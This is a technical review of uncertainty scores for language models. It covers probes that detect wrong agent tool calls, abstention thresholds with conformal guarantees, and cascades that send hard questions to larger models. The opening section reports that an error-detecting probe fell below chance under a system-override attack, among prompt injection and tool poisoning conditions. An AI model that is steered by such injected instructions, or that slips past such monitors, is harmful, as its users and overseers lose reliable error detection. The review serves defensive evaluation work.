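In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) trained probes to detect wrong tool calls by AI agents, which use tools such as email and banking software. They trained the probes on ordinary tasks, then tested them under three kinds of attack: prompt injection, system override and tool poisoning. A tool call counted as wrong if it didn't match the benchmark's reference, for example because the agent chose the wrong tool or supplied the wrong arguments.

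Three simple scores served as baselines for the probes: the average entropy of the next-token distribution during the tool call, the average negative log-probability of the call's tokens, and disagreement among four sampled tool calls. Only disagreement uses the model's outputs alone. Under the system override, the probe for Qwen2.5-14B had an AUROC of 0.431, worse than guessing, while token entropy reached 0.758, log-probability 0.744 and disagreement 0.730. The differences between this probe and the three baselines were the only AUROC differences, across three models and four conditions, that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

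The attack doesn't explain all of the probes' weakness. Even on ordinary tasks, their AUROCs were only 0.62 to 0.70. Token entropy had a higher AUROC than the probe in all 12 combinations of model and condition, but the probe did better than disagreement among samples in four of them. The three models together provided only 1,027 suitable training records, and Bhandari and Lingthep trained separate probes for each step of a task where they could.

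The comparison also left out 311 cases in which an agent should have used a tool but didn't. Token scores for a tool call can't be computed without a call. The probe reads the hidden state before the call, so it can still produce a score, but the comparison doesn't reflect this advantage.

### Why the results are compatible

SAPLMA detected wrong tool calls with an average AUROC of 0.89 in *OpenHalDet*, while the probes in the attack study did no better than 0.70 on ordinary tasks. These results can both hold because the experiments differed. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues trained and tested on examples from the same dataset of tool calls. In the attack study, Bhandari and Lingthep kept whole tasks out of training, followed agents through several steps, and had few examples for each probe. The probes also used different hidden states. SAPLMA used an average over the tokens of the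 finished answer, while the other probes used a single state from before the tool call.

The type of error also matters. On TruthfulQA, a model often repeats a misconception, so its samples agree and its self-assessment rates the wrong answer as correct. A probe can succeed there because its training labels mark which answers are false. On ordinary science questions, the model's token probabilities already separate most right answers from wrong ones, so hidden states add little. In an agent under attack, an instruction may change how the model represents the situation. A probe trained on runs without attacks then applies its rule in a different setting, while a disagreement score still measures whether the model would make the same call again.

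Such changes also affect an untrained score. Between ordinary tasks and the system override, the AUROC of disagreement rose from 0.677 to 0.730 for Qwen2.5-14B but fell from 0.704 to 0.645 for Qwen2.5-7B. Disagreement would fail completely against an attack that makes an agent choose the same harmful action every time. Its advantage is that it has no learned direction that can be reversed.

Much of the remaining difference comes from the choice of baseline. In the multiple-choice test by Li, Ma and Wang, adding the same hidden states from Qwen raised AUROC by 0.029 or 0.257, depending on what the baseline already contained. The AUROC of a probe used alone can't show which gain a user should expect. Someone who already has token probabilities and several samples should expect the smaller one, unless the model often repeats its errors.

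### Labels, access and repeated answers

A probe takes very little extra computation, since the model has already produced the hidden states and the probe only multiplies and adds. Most of the work is in labeling answers. Using the simple rule based on average vectors, Cho and colleagues measured an AUROC for Qwen2-7B on TruthfulQA of 0.64 with 10 labeled answers, 0.78 with 25, 0.87 with 100 and 0.91 with 400.

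These sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which is easy to arrange when the dataset supplies both. In practice, a developer has to find the wrong answers among the model's own. If the model is right 95% of the time, collecting 200 errors means grading about 4,000 answers. The developer therefore has to grade more answers to train a probe for a better model, and may need to repeat the work for each subject and each new version of the model. Cho and colleagues found that even within the GPT-2 family, a probe trained on one model worked poorly or not at all on another.

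Semantic entropy probes don't need the labels, but training them requires sampled answers. If training uses ten samples for each of 2,000 questions, the developer generates 20,000 answers in advance. Computing semantic entropy directly from ten samples per question would require as many answers after 2,000 user questions. Beyond that point the probe takes less compute, provided that it still works on the questions users ask.

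Output-only scores need no training, but they require several more answers to every question. Kossen and colleagues estimate that semantic entropy takes 5 to 10 times as much computation as a single answer. For models that reason at length before answering, generating several answers can be slow as well as expensive. Token probabilities require neither training labels nor repeated sampling, so they are attractive for quick decisions such as whether to send a question to a larger model.

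For many users, access determines which methods they can use. If a provider returns only text, the alternative to an output-only score is a probe on a second model that reads the text, as in the tests by Tan and colleagues. The model's developer has full access and could offer customers a score without revealing the hidden states used to compute it.

Most of the evidence comes from small open models. The models in the TruthfulQA study had at most 14 billion parameters, and those in the tests of added value and tool errors had 7 to 14 billion. Kossen and colleagues included 70-billion-parameter models, but these were Llama 2 and Llama 3. None of the comparisons in this section measured hidden states in a leading commercial model. In Cho and colleagues' tests, probes worked somewhat better on the larger models within a family, which gives some reason to expect useful signals in even larger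 models. But a larger model may also have better token probabilities, so measuring how much its hidden states add would require testing both signals on the same answers.

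## Abstaining when the score is high

The simplest way to abstain is to compare an uncertainty score with a threshold. The system answers if the score is at or below the threshold and otherwise declines, for instance by replying that it doesn't know. A higher threshold lets through more answers, both right and wrong.

Three rates describe how such a gate performs. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers. The error rate among answered questions, or selective risk, is the share of those answers that are wrong. The error rate over all questions counts the same wrong answers but divides by every question asked, including those the system declined. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) calls this last rate the confident-error rate and treats it as the safety target. The three are related by

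error rate over all questions = coverage × error rate among answered questions.

Huang (2026) warns in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* that the error rate over all questions may fall only because the system answers fewer of them. Suppose a model is wrong 20% of the time and the system declines half of all questions at random. The error rate over all questions falls to 10%, but 20% of the answers users receive are still wrong.

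A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among answered questions against coverage as the threshold moves. Suppose a system ranks ten questions from least to most uncertain, and its answers to the third, seventh, ninth and tenth are wrong. The table shows some points on its curve.

| Questions answered | Wrong answers | Error rate among answered | Error rate over all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
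| 3 | 1 | 33% | 10% |
| 6 | 1 | 17% | 10% |
| 8 | 2 | 25% | 20% |
| 10 | 4 | 40% | 40% |

Tightening this gate so that it passes three answers instead of six doubles the error rate among answered questions, because it removes three right answers and keeps the wrong one. The share of all questions answered wrongly never rises as the gate tightens, because declining a question can't add a wrong answer.

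The area under the risk-coverage curve summarizes it in one number. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, subtract the area for an ideal ranking, with which the model declines every wrong answer before any right one. Like AUROC, the area covers all thresholds, but a medical system might use only the strictest, so they also set several target error rates and measure how far the actual rates differ from them.

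### When declining costs less than answering

Let p be the calibrated probability that an answer is wrong. Suppose that a right answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs E and declining costs D. Answering then costs pE on average, so the system should decline when

pE > D, or p > D/E.

If an error costs $20 and declining costs $2 (the cost of having a person look up the answer), the system should decline whenever the chance of error is above 10%. If an error costs $200 instead, the threshold falls to 1%.

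How much a user loses when the system declines to answer depends on what the system does instead. Huang gives the example of a document that states where something happened but not when. A reply that gives the place and withholds the date is more useful than no answer.

A developer can use entropy or embedding distance to estimate p, the probability that an answer is wrong, only after calibrating it on labeled questions. For semantic entropy from five samples, the developer measures the error rate at each of the seven possible values. Suppose the model is wrong on 8% of questions where all five samples agree, 25% where they split four to one, and more where they split further. If declining costs $2 and a wrong answer costs $20, the system should answer only when all five agree. If a wrong answer costs $200, it should decline every question. The measured error rates apply only to that model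 and that kind of question.

### One threshold, several models

*Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026) tests a rule for abstaining that uses a fixed threshold. The model answers a question once at temperature 0 and then several times at temperature 1. It then judges whether each sample names the same person, place or thing as the first answer. The system gives the first answer if at least half of the samples match it, and otherwise declines.

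The table shows results on TriviaQA, as percentages of all questions except where noted. The last column gives the ratio E/D above which the gate is worth using under the cost rule.

| Model | Right, no gate | Wrong, no gate | Right, gate | Wrong, gate | Declined, gate | Wrong among answered, gate | Break-even E/D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.9 | 14.8 | 58.4 | 2.1 | 39.5 | 3 | 2.7 |
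| Gemma 2 9B | 77.0 | 22.0 | 74.0 | 11.3 | 14.6 | 13 | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.8 | 23.1 | 72.8 | 13.7 | 13.5 | 16 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.1 | 32.2 | 54.9 | 6.9 | 38.1 | 11 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 55.5 | 40.5 | 14.8 | 1.7 | 83.4 | 10 | 2.0 |

For Llama 3.1 8B, the gate removed most of the errors but also more than a quarter of the right answers. Per 100 questions, the model made 12.7 fewer errors and refused 34.2 more times, so the gate is worth using only if an error is at least 2.7 times as bad as a refusal.

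The same rule made one model decline 13.5% of questions and another 83.4%, partly because each model judged its own samples. Altinisik and colleagues observed that the smaller Qwen and Llama models often failed to check consistency reliably, and suggested using a stronger model as the judge. The threshold didn't work equally well across question sets either. Of the questions it answered, Gemma 2 9B got 13% wrong on TriviaQA, 38% on NQ-Open and 44% on HotpotQA.

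Altinisik and colleagues also trained the models to check their own answers before replying. After this training, Llama 3.1 8B answered 75.8% of the TriviaQA questions correctly and 9.7% wrongly. The sampling gate is better than the training only if a wrong answer is more than about 3.3 times as bad as declining to answer.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration uses labeled questions to choose a threshold with a guaranteed limit on errors. The developer first sets a target α, the highest acceptable chance that the system answers a question wrongly. The next step is to run the system on n questions with known answers, the calibration set, and record each answer's score and whether it is right. For every possible threshold τ, the developer counts k(τ), the number of wrong answers the system would give, and then chooses the loosest threshold for which

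(k(τ) + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

If no threshold qualifies, the system declines every question.

With 199 calibration questions and a target of 10%, k + 1 can be at most 20, so the gate may let through at most 19 wrong answers. Suppose the score is semantic entropy from five samples, and the system would give 12 wrong answers at a threshold of 0, 17 at 0.50, 19 at 0.67 and 24 at 0.95. The developer chooses 0.67, so the system answers when the samples all agree or split four to one or three to two.

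The guarantee comes from treating the next user's question as the 200th in the set. A developer who knew all 200 outcomes could choose the loosest threshold that gives at most 20 wrong answers. If the questions are in random order, the new one is as likely as any other to be among those 20, so its chance of getting a wrong answer is at most 20/200, or 10%. The developer doesn't know the new question's outcome, so they allow only 19 errors on the other 199, which leaves room for the new answer to be wrong. The resulting threshold is at least as strict as the one based on all 200 outcomes. A stricter threshold can't add errors, so the 10% limit still holds.

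This argument needs two assumptions. The first is that the calibration questions and the new question are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Independent draws from the same source satisfy this, but calibrating on TriviaQA and then answering questions like those in HotpotQA violates it, and the error rates for Gemma 2 9B show how large the difference can be. The second assumption is that the loss never rises as the gate tightens. The loss here is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 otherwise, so it meets this condition.

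The proof holds even if the scores are random numbers, but the system would then have to decline more questions to meet the limit. The calibration set needs at least 9 questions for a target of 10% and 99 for a target of 1%, because 1/(n + 1) must not exceed α even when there are no errors.

The 10% limit is also an average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can produce a gate with a higher error rate. A developer who wants 95% confidence that the chosen gate stays within the limit needs a wider margin. With 199 questions, a margin based on Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on chance variation, allows only 2 errors instead of 19, while an exact binomial calculation allows 12.

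### What the guarantee covers

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024), Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues applied this method to Gemini Pro, which is now several generations old. The model answered each question once at temperature 0 and ten times at temperature 0.9. It then rated how similar each sample was to the first answer, and the number of matches was the confidence score. A second score, the expected match count, used token probabilities to give fractional values.

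The table shows averages for the largest calibration sets, 800 questions from TriviaQA and 3,200 from Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when a person could have done something.

| Questions | Target | Score | Declined | Wrong, over all questions | Wrong, among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 20% | Match count | 14.0% | 13.4% | 16% |
| TriviaQA | 20% | Expected match count | 11.5% | 14.2% | 16% |
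| TriviaQA | 10% | Match count | 100% | 0% | none answered |
| TriviaQA | 10% | Expected match count | 65.3% | 7.1% | 20% |
| Temporal Sequences | 10% | Match count | 11.2% | 6.5% | 7% |
| Temporal Sequences | 5% | Match count | 40.5% | 1.5% | 3% |

The error rate over all questions stayed below the target in every row. But when the target for the expected match count on TriviaQA fell from 20% to 10%, the error rate among answered questions rose from 16% to 20%. About 87% of the additional refusals replaced correct answers. A user who reads "10% risk" as the chance that a displayed answer is wrong would underestimate that chance by half.

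The extra 1 in the formula mattered most for small calibration sets. With 20 TriviaQA questions and a target of 10%, choosing the loosest threshold that met the target on the calibration data gave an average error rate of 12.5% for the expected match count. The conformal rule gave 6.4% but declined 67% of questions instead of 34%.

Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, instead aim to keep the error rate among answered questions at or below a target α. Their loss is 0 if the system declines, 1 − α if it answers wrongly and −α if it answers correctly. The average loss is zero or less exactly when the error rate meets the target. With a target of 15%, for example, 15 wrong answers add 15 × 0.85 = 12.75 to the total loss, and 85 correct answers subtract the same amount (85 × 0.15).

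This loss can rise as the threshold gets stricter, because withholding a correct answer raises its contribution from −α to 0, so the usual proof fails. Lin and Dong instead require the condition to hold, with a small safety margin, at the chosen threshold and at all stricter candidates. Their guarantee holds only in the limit as the calibration set grows.

The tests used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with a target error rate of 15%. On CoQA, using semantic entropy and a related score, the system answered 46.2% of questions, and 14.3% of those answers were wrong. On MedMCQA, a set of medical multiple-choice questions, it answered 58.7% with an error rate of 13.8%, but those scores came from the probabilities of the options, which a user who sees only text doesn't have. A method based on Hoeffding's inequality answered a smaller share of the questions, by about 6 percentage points on CoQA and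 7 on MedMCQA.

A conformal guarantee can also apply only to correct answers. In *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy*, Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi (2026) sample ten answers, cluster their embeddings and compute a normalized entropy. They raise the score when the clusters look fragile, for example when the largest is loose or small. They calibrate only on questions answered correctly, setting the threshold so that a share 1 − α of them passes.

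The theorem guarantees that a right answer passes with probability at least 1 − α. It doesn't limit how many wrong answers pass, although the paper's abstract claims a limit on the error rate among accepted answers. If the score were unrelated to correctness, a gate that passed 90% of right answers would also pass about 90% of wrong ones.

Karimi and colleagues report that with α at 10%, the system answered 75.8% of questions and got 8.8% of those wrong. At 5% the figures were 55.4% and 4.4%, and at 20% they were 89.4% and 17.8%. These results are hard to reconcile with the method. A smaller α should loosen the threshold, since more right answers have to pass, yet the system answered fewer questions. The figures for 20% also contradict each other. The paper also reports that 83.5% of right answers passed, which implies that about 12% of all answers were wrong, but the wrong answers that passed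 would alone make up about 16%.

### How consistent errors limit a gate

Consistent errors get the lowest possible uncertainty score, so a gate can't block them without also blocking every correct answer with that score. Suppose 130 of the 199 calibration questions have an entropy of 0, and 20 of those answers are wrong. The strictest threshold that allows any answers lets through all 20 errors, one more than a 10% target permits. The system therefore declines every question, including 110 that it would have answered correctly. If only 19 were wrong, it would answer all 130, and the guarantee is valid in both cases.

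This explains why the match-count gate declined all of TriviaQA. Its strictest setting short of declining everything requires all ten samples to match the first answer. Even that setting missed the 10% target, so wrong answers with full agreement must have made up about 10% or more of the calibration questions. Under the 20% target, the system answered 86% of the test questions. Lowering the target to 10% removed wrong answers to 13.4% of the questions and right answers to about 73%.

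Answering a random half of the tied questions would avoid such a collapse. In the example with 130 ties, the system would give about 55 right answers and 10 wrong ones, well within the limit. However, about 15% of the displayed answers would still be wrong, the same share as if it had answered all 130.

Abstaining when entropy is above a threshold can't reduce the error rate among answered questions below the rate at an entropy of 0, unless the error rate is lower at some higher entropy. Phillips and colleagues call this kind of limit a "risk floor". With Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, entropy-based gates couldn't reduce the error rate to 15% while letting the model answer a useful share of questions. When the researchers tuned thresholds to stricter targets on calibration data, the error rates on new questions stayed well above those targets.

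The adjustment by Karimi and colleagues leaves the floor in place because it multiplies the odds u/(1 − u), where u is the normalized entropy, by a factor between 1 and 2. In their example, nine of ten samples name Sydney as the capital of Australia and one names Canberra. The adjustment raises the score from 0.55 to 0.62, above the threshold of 0.58, so the system declines to answer. If all ten samples named Sydney, u and the adjusted score would both be 0, and the system would answer "Sydney".

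Phillips and colleagues lowered the floor by combining entropy with a probe trained to predict correctness. The probe can give different scores to questions that all have an entropy of 0. In tests on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the combination generally improved the risk-coverage curve and brought error rates closer to their targets. The clearest exception was semantic entropy on MedicalQA, the hardest question set, where adding the probe didn't reliably help meet the targets. Someone who sees only the model's text can't add this probe to the gate.

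## Sending hard questions to a larger model

When an answer's estimated uncertainty is high, a system can send the question to a larger model instead of declining to answer. In a cascade, a small model answers every question first, and the system uses a score to decide whether to return that answer or send the question to a larger, more expensive model. Moslem and Kelleher (2026), in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, distinguish cascading from choosing a model before any model has answered. FrugalGPT, an early cascade, called models in a fixed order until a small trained classifier gave an answer a high enough score. AutoMix had the small model check its own answer.

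A system can use disagreement among sampled answers, instead of a trained classifier, to decide which questions to send to a larger model. It asks the small model the same question several times and sends the question to the larger model if the disagreement score is above a threshold.

*Confident or Seek Stronger* (Chuang, Yu et al., 2025) compared eight uncertainty methods for deciding when to send a question to a larger model, using eight small models and 14 datasets. Trained probes and perplexity, which is calculated from token probabilities, consistently did best, while stated confidence did poorly. The only method based on sampled answers measured word overlap, so the results don't show how well NLI or embedding scores would have done.

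### Errors the larger model can fix

A gate for abstaining has to predict whether an answer is wrong. A gate for escalation has to predict whether the larger model would do better, which is a different question. Let s and l be the chances that the small and large models answer a question correctly. Escalating it changes the expected accuracy by

l − s = P(small wrong, large right) − P(small right, large wrong).

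The first term is the chance that the large model corrects a wrong answer, and the second is the chance that it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proved that the best rule is to send a question to the large model when l − s exceeds the cost of the call, expressed in the same units as accuracy.

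Errors that the larger model can fix are most likely on questions of medium difficulty, because the small model already gets easy questions right and both models fail on the hardest ones. The table illustrates this, assuming the two models' errors are independent at each level of difficulty.

| Difficulty | Small model right | Large model right | Fixable error | Right answer lost | Gain from escalating |
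|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 98% | 5% | 2% | 3 points |
| Middling | 40% | 85% | 51% | 6% | 45 points |
| High | 2% | 10% | 10% | 2% | 8 points |

Escalation helps far more on questions of medium difficulty than on the hardest ones, but a gate that ranked these questions by the small model's chance of error would escalate the hardest first. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that the small model's confidence is enough to decide which questions to escalate if the large model is equally likely to be right on every question. Relying on that confidence can fail badly if the large model does well on only some kinds of questions.

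Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing*, measured how much this matters. They estimated each model's chance of being right by extensive sampling and compared several routing rules on three benchmarks. When the system could escalate at most 40% of questions, even perfect knowledge of the small model's chance of error did worse than a rule based on disagreement between the two models. Their preferred score is

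P(large model disagrees with the small model's answer) − P(large model disagrees with itself).

Suppose the small model answers that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1887. If the large model answers 1889 in 90% of samples and 1899 in the rest, its answers always differ from 1887, and two of them differ from each other 18% of the time, so the score is 1 − 0.18 = 0.82. If the large model instead spreads its answers evenly over five years, including 1887, both probabilities are 0.8 and the score is 0, because the large model is also uncertain.

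Calculating this score directly would require calling the large model, so Noorani and colleagues train a predictor of it on answers collected in advance from both models. The training doesn't require known correct answers. The score uses the large model's distribution in place of the truth, so it overestimates the benefit of escalating a question when the large model consistently makes an error of its own.

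Developers can also train a router on labeled examples of fixable errors, meaning small-model errors that the large model corrects. *Language Model Cascades* (2024) did this with features from token probabilities. *Signed Rescue Routing* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained one predictor for fixable errors and another for questions that only the small model gets right, then subtracted the second prediction from the first. On multiple-choice questions with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, its accuracy was 69.4% when half the questions were escalated, compared with 68.1% for a router trained to predict the small model's errors and 68.9% for always using the large model.

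However, some figures in that paper conflict. It reports that when 25% of questions were escalated, 69% of the calls to the large model fixed an error. That would be 17% of all questions, but the large model could fix an error on only 12.4% of all questions. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for the method.

### Semantic entropy on school mathematics

Pishehvar and colleagues tested whether the semantic entropy of a small model's answers can be used to choose which questions to send to a larger model. They used Gemma 3 1B as the small model and Gemma 3 12B as the larger one, on 250 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. They sampled ten answers per problem from the small model at temperature 0.7, then extracted the final number from each and clustered those numbers, which avoids the faults they had found when clustering full responses. They took the answer from the largest cluster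 as the small model's answer.

The small model got 37.2% of the problems right and the large model 48.4%. At least one of them was right on 57.2%, so both were right on 28.4%, only the large model on 20.0%, only the small model on 8.8%, and neither on 42.8%.

| | Large model right | Large model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Small model right | 28.4% | 8.8% |
| Small model wrong | 20.0% | 42.8% |

Semantic entropy predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.871, but the AUROC was 0.734 for fixable errors, where the larger model was right. Most of this gap comes from the problems that both models got wrong. The small model's answers can vary just as much on those problems as on fixable errors, since its uncertainty doesn't depend on whether the larger model can solve them. Even a perfect error detector that gave every error the same score would have an AUROC of only 0.73 for fixable errors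 on this set of problems.

The table gives the results when Pishehvar and colleagues used the entropy to choose which problems to escalate to the large model. "Harmful" is the share of escalated problems on which the large model replaced a right answer with a wrong one. "Wasted" is the share on which the small model was already right, so it includes the harmful cases.

| Escalated | Accuracy | Accuracy, random escalation | Harmful | Wasted |
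|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 42.4% | 39.1% | 2.3% | 9.3% |
| 37% | 50.0% | 41.3% | 2.2% | 8.7% |
| 56% | 52.8% | 43.5% | 4.3% | 13.5% |
| 77% | 51.6% | 46.0% | 7.3% | 20.7% |
| 89% | 49.6% | 47.3% | 8.5% | 30.0% |

The cascade's largest accuracy advantage over random escalation was 9.3 percentage points, with 56% of problems escalated. At that threshold, it was also 4.4 points more accurate than the large model alone, because it kept the small model's correct answers to some problems that the large model would have answered incorrectly.

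The percentages imply that about 140 problems were escalated at this threshold. The large model fixed 45 of the 50 fixable errors and replaced 6 right answers with wrong ones. Both models were wrong on more than half of the escalated problems. The "wasted" measure leaves these problems out, although the calls cost just as much and improved nothing.

The cascade's lead over the large model alone is only 11 answers. It kept 16 right answers that the large model would have got wrong, but it missed 5 errors that the large model would have fixed. The lead would probably shrink on new problems, because the 56% threshold was the best one for these.

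On a separate sample of 150 problems, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.863 for the small model's errors, almost the same as in the first sample. For fixable errors, the AUROC fell to 0.648, though the confidence intervals of the two samples overlap. The result still comes from only one dataset and one pair of models.

An accuracy of 48.4% on school mathematics also seems low for a model with 12 billion parameters. Pishehvar and colleagues limited each answer to 256 tokens, which may have cut some solutions short. In that case, the number extracted as the final answer could be any intermediate result, so the answers would be both wrong and inconsistent. Some of the entropy's success might then come from detecting unfinished solutions.

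### Checking whether the score only tracks difficulty

An earlier experiment by the same group produced a similar AUROC but turned out to show nothing useful about semantic entropy. It used synthetic arithmetic problems whose difficulty depended on the number of digits and operations. On 96 problems, semantic entropy predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.830 in one run and 0.867 in another.

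Pishehvar and colleagues then scored each problem by its difficulty alone, using a simple text-matching rule that counts the digits and operations in the question without calling any model. The rule had AUROCs of 0.839 and 0.830 in the two runs. Both runs used the same problems and models, so the change of 0.037 in the entropy's AUROC came from random sampling. The differences between the entropy's AUROCs and the rule's are no larger than that. Sampling ten answers and comparing them with NLI added no information beyond what was in the question.

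On GSM8K, Pishehvar and colleagues compared entropy with a measure of difficulty, the number of calculation lines in the reference solution, which a working system wouldn't have. Entropy predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.871, compared with only 0.649 for the number of lines. Entropy must therefore contain information about a problem beyond the number of steps it requires.

Fixable errors should be most common on problems of medium difficulty. Ranking problems by difficulty is therefore an unfair baseline for predicting them, because it puts the hardest problems first even though neither model can solve them. Pishehvar and colleagues added a second baseline, which scores a problem by how often fixable errors occur among other problems of similar difficulty. This baseline can capture a peak at medium difficulty, but it requires the outcomes of those other problems.

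For fixable errors on GSM8K, the plain difficulty ranking had an AUROC of 0.522 and the adjusted one 0.499, so neither was better than guessing. The plain ranking's low score fits the idea of a peak, but the adjusted ranking should have done better if there were one. This experiment therefore doesn't confirm the peak, possibly because the number of solution steps is a poor measure of how hard a problem is for these models.

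Another check is to compare the large model with an oracle, an imaginary router that always makes the right choice. The oracle's lead over the large model equals the share of questions that only the small model gets right. This was 8.8 percentage points on GSM8K but only 2.1 on the synthetic problems. Routing by any score could therefore have beaten the large model by at most 2.1 points on the synthetic problems, even though the large model was far more accurate than the small one (65.6% against 38.5% in one run).

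A cascade can save money even when the oracle's lead is small. If the small model is right on many questions, the cascade can match the large model's accuracy with fewer large-model calls. The oracle's lead limits gains in accuracy, but the cost depends on how many questions the system escalates and how it chooses them.

In preliminary tests on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure people and things, both models failed on 72% of the questions. The larger model correctly answered every question that the small model did. Pishehvar and colleagues stopped testing escalation on PopQA because a larger model can't help when it also lacks the fact. They conclude that such questions need retrieval.

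Their early results also show how misleading small tests can be. In a pilot with 15 synthetic problems, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.929 for the small model's errors and 0.620 for fixable errors. On 100 problems, every score they tried had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.53 for fixable errors.

### The cost of sampling first

Measuring disagreement requires several small-model calls for every question, including those the system then escalates. Let one small-model call cost 1 unit and one large-model call cost g units. With k samples per question and a share r of questions escalated, the average cost per question is

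k + rg.

Always calling the large model costs g. The cascade is cheaper only if k + rg < g, which means g(1 − r) > k, or

g > k/(1 − r).

In the GSM8K test, the small model answered each question 10 times (k = 10), and the best results came from sending 56% of questions to the large model (r = 0.56). At these settings, the cascade saves money only if a call to the large model costs at least 23 times as much as a call to the small one. Pishehvar and colleagues estimate this ratio, g, at 12 from the number of parameters. The cascade then costs as much as 10 + 0.56 × 12 = 16.7 small-model calls per question, against 12 for always calling the large model.

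A better score wouldn't have solved this problem. With ten samples, even a perfect router that escalated only the 20% of problems with fixable errors would use 10 + 0.2 × 12 = 12.4 units. A perfect detector of the small model's errors would use 17.5 units, because it would escalate 62.8% of problems.

Using fewer samples narrowly solved the problem. Pishehvar and colleagues repeated the test with three, five and ten samples. The AUROC for the small model's errors was 0.791, 0.865 and 0.862, respectively. For fixable errors, it was 0.630, 0.693 and 0.682. The ten-sample figures differ from those of the main test because the models generated new answers.

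With five samples, the cascade escalated 55% of problems, used 11.6 units and answered 52.0% of problems correctly, compared with 12 units and 48.4% for the large model alone. Adding token probabilities to the score reduced escalation to 40% and usage to 9.8 units, with 50.8% accuracy, but users who see only text can't do this.

Entropy alone saves nothing if g is below 11.1, and the assumed value of 12 is only slightly higher. Parameter counts are only a rough guide to price, since real costs also depend on the hardware and how efficiently it batches requests. The calculation leaves out the cost of running the NLI classifier and assumes that both models write answers of similar length. Measuring g on the system that will run the cascade would be more reliable than assuming a value.

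*A Feasibility Condition for Confidence-Gated Tiered LLM Inference* (Ahuja, 2026) analyzes the same tradeoff using the ratio of small-model to large-model cost. This ratio depends on who owns the hardware. If a company pays for every call to both models, the samples can easily cost more than they save. If the small model runs on a phone or server the user already owns, another call costs almost nothing, so the quality of the score matters most. The samples still take time and energy, which may be limited on a phone.

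Mudgal (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested semantic entropy on small models running on a consumer computer, using five samples per question, seven pairs of models and five question sets. The cascade, which sends hard questions to a larger model, used more tokens than a single answer from the small model in all 35 combinations of model pair and question set, typically around 640 per question instead of 2 to 120.

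The gain in accuracy depended strongly on the larger model. For SmolLM2-360M, accuracy rose by an average of 26.0 percentage points with Phi-3.5-mini as the larger model, but by only 3.0 with SmolLM2-1.7B. Each combination had only 20 to 50 questions. Mudgal didn't compare the cascade with random escalation or with always calling the larger model, so the gains don't show how much the entropy contributed.

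In Mudgal's tests, Gemma 3 1B repeated the same wrong answers across samples, so its entropy was close to zero and the score never triggered escalation. Entropy worked well for the same model on GSM8K, and both studies sampled at temperature 0.7. The results probably differ because Mudgal's questions needed only a letter or a yes or no, while a worked GSM8K solution has many steps at which two samples can diverge. Developers have to test the score on the kind of question their system will receive, even if it has worked for the same model on other questions.

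### Reusing past outcomes

A system can avoid sampling answers to a new question by looking up how the models did on similar ones. Pishehvar and colleagues ran both models in advance on 150 GSM8K problems and stored each problem's embedding with the outcomes. For a new problem, the system computes one embedding instead of sampling ten answers, finds the stored problems with the closest embeddings, and takes a vote on their outcomes, giving closer problems more weight.

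On 60 synthetic arithmetic problems, the method predicted with an AUROC of 0.908 whether the large model would be right. On 100 new GSM8K problems, the AUROC fell to 0.518, about the same as guessing.

Pishehvar and colleagues had predicted this collapse. They tested whether a stored problem's neighbors could predict its difficulty. On the synthetic problems, predicted and actual difficulty had a rank correlation of 0.98. Problems with similar text also had similar numbers of digits and operations, so the method was just looking up difficulty. On GSM8K, where the wording doesn't show the number of steps, the correlation was only 0.23.

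The stored outcomes still helped somewhat to predict the small model's errors on GSM8K, with an AUROC of 0.607, compared with 0.872 for live semantic entropy. Escalating 56% of problems used about 6.8 units per question, little more than half of what always calling the large model would use. Random escalation would use almost the same amount, so the stored outcomes only have to beat chance to be useful. But with such a low AUROC, the cascade would probably be less accurate than the large model alone.

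Building the collection also took 22 units per problem (ten small-model calls and one large-model call), or 3,300 units in total. The system would have saved that many units, compared with always calling the large model, after about 635 questions. Switching to new models would require collecting the outcomes again.

Moslem and Kelleher train a router on semantic entropy. They sample answers from both models on training questions and compare the entropies to decide which model should answer each question. A classifier then learns to make this choice from the question's embedding, so the finished router needs no sampling. But entropy can't identify consistent errors, so a large model that repeats the same mistake could look like the better choice.

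### Spending more only on unstable answers

Another way to reduce computation is to stop sampling once the result is clear. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports that a 2023 method that stopped once the answers converged reduced the number of samples by a factor of up to 7.9 and lost less than 0.1% in accuracy. A cascade can also stop when it finds disagreement. If its rule is to escalate unless all five samples agree, it can escalate as soon as two answers differ, without drawing the remaining samples.

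*Concise-9B* (2026) applies a similar idea to a model that reasons at length. After the first solution, the system obtains short readouts of the model's answer, about 48 tokens each, and generates another full solution only if the readouts disagree with the first answer. The comparison method always generates two solutions and adds a third if they disagree. The readout method solved 1,979 problems, against 1,984 for the comparison method, and used 67% as many tokens. It accepted the first solution for 82.7% of problems.

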